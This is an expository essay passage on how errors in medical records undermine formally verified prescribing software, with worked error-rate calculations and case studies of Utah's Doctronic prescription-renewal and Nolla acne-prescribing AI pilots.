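Suppose a program must never order a certain drug for a patient whose record contains a code for a contraindication, a condition that makes the drug dangerous. A verifier has proved that the program always obeys. A patient with the condition can then receive the drug only if the code is missing. If a share π of patients have the condition and the code has sensitivity *s*, the share of decisions that violate the rule's real purpose is

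*v* = π(1 − *s*).

The program also refuses the drug to patients who have the code but not the condition. If the code's specificity is *t*, their share of all decisions is

*w* = (1 − π)(1 − *t*).

The table applies both formulas to 100,000 decisions, assuming that 5% of patients have the condition.

| | More accurate code | Less accurate code |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 44.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 90.0% |
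| Patients with the condition who get the drug | 430 | 2,800 |
| Patients without the condition who are refused it | 380 | 9,500 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 5% is invented, and the accuracy figures mark the middle half of the studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed. Those studies covered many diseases, and a code with high sensitivity need not have high specificity. Many patients who take a drug they should avoid also come to no harm, so not every violation causes an injury.

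Patients with real orders for the drug would also differ from a random sample. Doctors already avoid the drug for patients they know to have the condition, so fewer than 5% of orders would be for patients who have it. But those orders would mostly be for patients whose doctors don't know about the condition, and these patients are the least likely to have the code. Sensitivity on real orders could therefore be well below the published figure.

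All 430 violations come from errors in the record, because the program works correctly. Raising the code's sensitivity from 91.4% to 95.7% would prevent half of them, while a better proof would not prevent any.

### Checking a second record

Engineers often reduce failures by adding a second component that does the same job. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that detects objects with several sensors. If two sensors each fail at most once in *n* cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in *n*² cases.

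A hospital could try the same with records by checking the family doctor's list as well as its own and refusing the drug if either contains the code. If each record independently misses 8.6% of cases, both miss 0.086², or about 0.74%, and violations fall from 430 to about 37 per 100,000. But either record can now cause a wrong refusal, so if false codes are also independent, wrong refusals rise from 380 to about 760.

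The figure of 37 is right only if a gap in one record doesn't make a gap in the other more likely. Copying between records breaks this assumption. When a patient leaves hospital, the family doctor may update the problem list from the discharge summary, and at the next admission a hospital doctor may paste that list into the notes. A condition missing at the start is then missing from both records.

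Let *c* be the share of patients whose second record is simply a copy of the first. If the other entries are independent and equally accurate, the violation rate is

*v* = π(1 − *s*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)].

This gives 37 violations per 100,000 with no copying and about 233 with half the records copied. If every record is a copy, the number is 430 again because the second check prevents no additional violations.

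Two records can also have the same gap even if neither was copied from the other. Early kidney disease often causes no symptoms, so a patient who has never had a blood test will have no kidney disease code in any record. But a second record would have helped Margaret McNaughton, whose family doctor had recorded the penicillin allergy missing from her hospital admission record.

A designer can test whether the two records are independent by using a sample of patients known to have the condition. If they are independent, both would lack the code for about 7 of every 1,000 patients. If reviewers found 40 instead, the violation rate would be about 200 per 100,000, not 37.

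### A hundred decisions in a row

A rate of 0.43% matters because a program makes many decisions. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues gives the probability that n decisions are all safe. For 100 decisions with ε = 0.0043, that probability is about 65%, which leaves roughly a one in three chance of at least one violation. The probability that all 100 are safe is about 6% for the less accurate code, with ε = 0.028, and about 96% with two independent records.

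The calculation applies to 100 different patients whose records fail independently. If the program makes 100 decisions about one patient and nobody updates the record, the probability that all 100 are safe is 99.57%, but about one patient in 230 receives the dangerous drug every time. This may be the greater worry for repeat prescriptions, because a single missing code can cause harm for years.

### When people adapt to the rule

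The spread of the anaemia code suggests that an error rate measured in advance may not last once decisions depend on the code. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely in tests. That record may no longer predict the car's safety if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

Doctors could respond similarly to a prescribing rule. If they find that the program blocks a useful drug for anyone with a code for mild kidney disease, some will stop adding the code for patients who, in their opinion, can take the drug. If the code's sensitivity falls from 91.4% to 80%, violations rise from 430 to 1,000 per 100,000. Some of these violations would be sensible exceptions, but the program couldn't identify them. Other doctors may stop checking kidney function because they expect the program to do it. The code would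 be as accurate as before, but fewer people would notice when it was missing.

Patients can adapt too. Someone whose own doctor refuses to renew a drug may try an online service that has less information about them. If this doubled the share of users with the condition to 10%, violations would also double, to 860, without any change in how doctors code.

Published error rates may already be out of date when a designer starts work. According to Campbell and colleagues, the studies they reviewed contain the most data for 2005 to 2013, and researchers have published fewer such studies since 2021. Few of the reviewed studies can therefore describe records written with the help of AI coding tools.

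### Possible remedies

One remedy is to include in the world model the probability that a patient with the condition has the code, given the hospital and the kind of staff who enter it. A missing code would then no longer imply a healthy patient. The verifier could then prove that violations stay below, say, 500 per 100,000. The model could also use other evidence, such as a prescription that doctors mainly give to people with kidney disease. However, someone would have to keep measuring these probabilities at each hospital.

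If nobody knows the sensitivity, the designer can use a worst-case range, much as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour. A range of 44.0% to 91.4% would let the designer promise at most 2,800 violations per 100,000. But a quarter of the studies found sensitivities below 44.0%. At about 15%, as for kidney disease in Alberta, there would be 4,250 violations. A wider range makes the promise safer but less useful, and a range that goes down to zero gives a limit of 5,000, the same as with no rule at all.

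Monitoring while the program runs could show when the error rate has changed. Reviewers might read the charts of 300 patients whom the program allowed to have the drug. At the original rate, they should find one or two with the contraindication, and if the rate doubled they should find two or three. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the hospital would have to review thousands of charts to detect the doubling. Reviewers would also miss any condition that appears nowhere in the chart. Comparing the codes with laboratory results, where those exist, would take less work.

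The most reliable remedy is to confirm the code with a test before acting, but its effect depends on which patients are tested. In the example with the more accurate code, 4,950 of the 100,000 patients have the code. Testing them would correct most of the 380 wrong refusals but none of the 430 violations. To prevent violations, the hospital has to test the 95,050 patients without the code. A test that detects 99% of cases would reduce the violations to about four, provided it doesn't tend to miss the same patients as the record.

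That much testing would be reasonable for a cheap blood test and a drug that can destroy the kidneys, but not for a scan and a drug that occasionally causes a rash. Unlike most diagnosis codes, though, a test result comes with a date and a method whose error rate researchers can measure. The date lets a rule require a result from the past 30 days.

### Three kinds of decision

Whether a proof can rely on codes depends on the decision as well as the code. A decision is about the patient if the right choice would change when the patient's true condition changed but the record stayed the same; otherwise, it is about the record. For decisions about the patient, it matters whether the program gets fresh evidence before it acts.

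| The decision is about | Example | What a proof can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | Assigning a hospital stay to a DRG | The result follows the rules for every possible record |
| The patient, with confirmation | Giving penicillin after a negative test dose | Nobody gets the drug without the required result, so the remaining risk depends on the test |
| The patient, from the record alone | Giving a drug because the record has no kidney code | A limit on violations, but only if the assumed error rates are still right |

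A case's inputs alone don't determine its kind. Cigna's software compares only codes, but its decisions are about patients, because their plans cover medically necessary care.

Making decisions about a patient from the record alone is sometimes acceptable. For example, a clinic could use codes to choose whom to remind about a flu vaccination, because an unnecessary reminder would do little harm. The clinic would need much better evidence to refuse someone the vaccine based on the same codes.

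### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI systems that would otherwise conflict with its licensing rules. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI system from the company Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the name, drug and dose from the photo. The AI then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that supplies pharmacies' dispensing records. Next, it asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and laboratory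 tests. A physician takes over if the sources conflict or the case seems complicated.

The system may renew only about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

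Some of the system's checks are about the record. A verifier could prove that the system never renews a drug that is not on the list, or a dose that differs from the latest one in Surescripts. Comparing the label with the dispensing record also catches some errors. If the software misreads a smudged "10 mg" on the label as "100 mg", the dispensing record will probably show a different dose. But both come from the same prescription, so they will match even if the original doctor chose the wrong dose.

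Whether a patient should still take a drug depends on the patient's current condition. A woman who takes metformin for diabetes might have worse kidney function than at her last appointment, yet feel well, collect her tablets on time and answer every question truthfully, so nothing would prompt the AI to call a physician. According to the memorandum, creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is relevant to metformin, but a dispensing record does not reliably include such results. The record may also lack new diagnoses, reactions to a single dose, and notes that a doctor has stopped the drug. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly objected that a renewal may require laboratory results and a fresh look at the patient's other conditions.

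The Utah office considered requiring the full health record or a video visit for every renewal, but instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. A strict requirement might exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also argued that ordinary renewals often happen without the full record. A pharmacist in Utah can already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own files, and a busy practice may approve requests with little review.

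This is a fair point about ordinary care, but the comparison is incomplete, as the memorandum itself states. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Changes over time also matter most in long-term treatment.

The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and adding safeguards for several other listed drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce blood clotting, the system would ask about bleeding and need current laboratory results on file. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. For the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, the patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. With these tests, the decision to renew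 these four drugs would no longer rest only on the record and the patient's answers, but metformin would still have no test requirement.

### What Doctronic's physician reviews measure

Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. Later descriptions differ. Nonalgorithmic applies the first two limits to each group of medicines separately, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

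Fierce Healthcare also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was appropriate, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician then reviewed these cases, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals.

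The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement therefore shows mainly that the AI applies medical guidelines much as a doctor would. It can't show how often the information was incomplete, just as two coders can agree about a chart that leaves out a disease. A physician who saw only the answers and dispensing record of the woman on metformin might approve her renewal too. The 9% are probably the most useful part of the results, because in those cases a doctor noticed something was missing.

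The first phase could also miss rare errors because it is short. Even if physicians could recognise every violation, a system that made one in 0.43% of decisions would make none in 250 independent decisions about a third of the time. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring about sudden reactions, but slow kidney damage might take much longer to notice.

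The system has been cautious so far. Physicians considered 31% of its escalations to them unnecessary. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. Patients would wait less, but the company would have to measure the error rate again because the first-phase rate would no longer apply.

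### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults give their health history and upload photographs of their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Physicians approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for roughly the next 500 after the AI issues them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that physicians will then check a weekly sample.

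Nolla's system has to interpret photographs, which raises the problem of perception again and should make the system harder to make safe than Doctronic's, which gets much of its information as text and drug names. But the photographs show the patient's skin at the time of the decision, which is a kind of confirmation, whereas Doctronic's system has no direct view of the patient's kidneys or heart. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, though again, their agreement doesn't show the recommendations were correct.

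Nolla's system can also choose only from a list of preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and its clinicians handle anything else. A verifier could prove that the software never prescribes a drug outside this list, whatever the photographs show. That guarantee covers only the output, so it holds even if the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne. It limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, but not the harm from leaving the other disease untreated.

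Part of the decision still depends on what patients report. Doctors avoid prescribing tazarotene, an acne cream, during pregnancy. If tazarotene were on the list, a photograph of the patient's face could not show whether the cream was safe for her. The system would have to rely on her answer about whether she was pregnant or ask for a pregnancy test.

Mistakes about the acne itself should be easier to discover than mistakes in Doctronic's renewals, because a patient can see whether a cream is working but needs a blood test to find out that metformin is no longer safe. Acne patients also check in every week, and those who do not improve go to a clinician.
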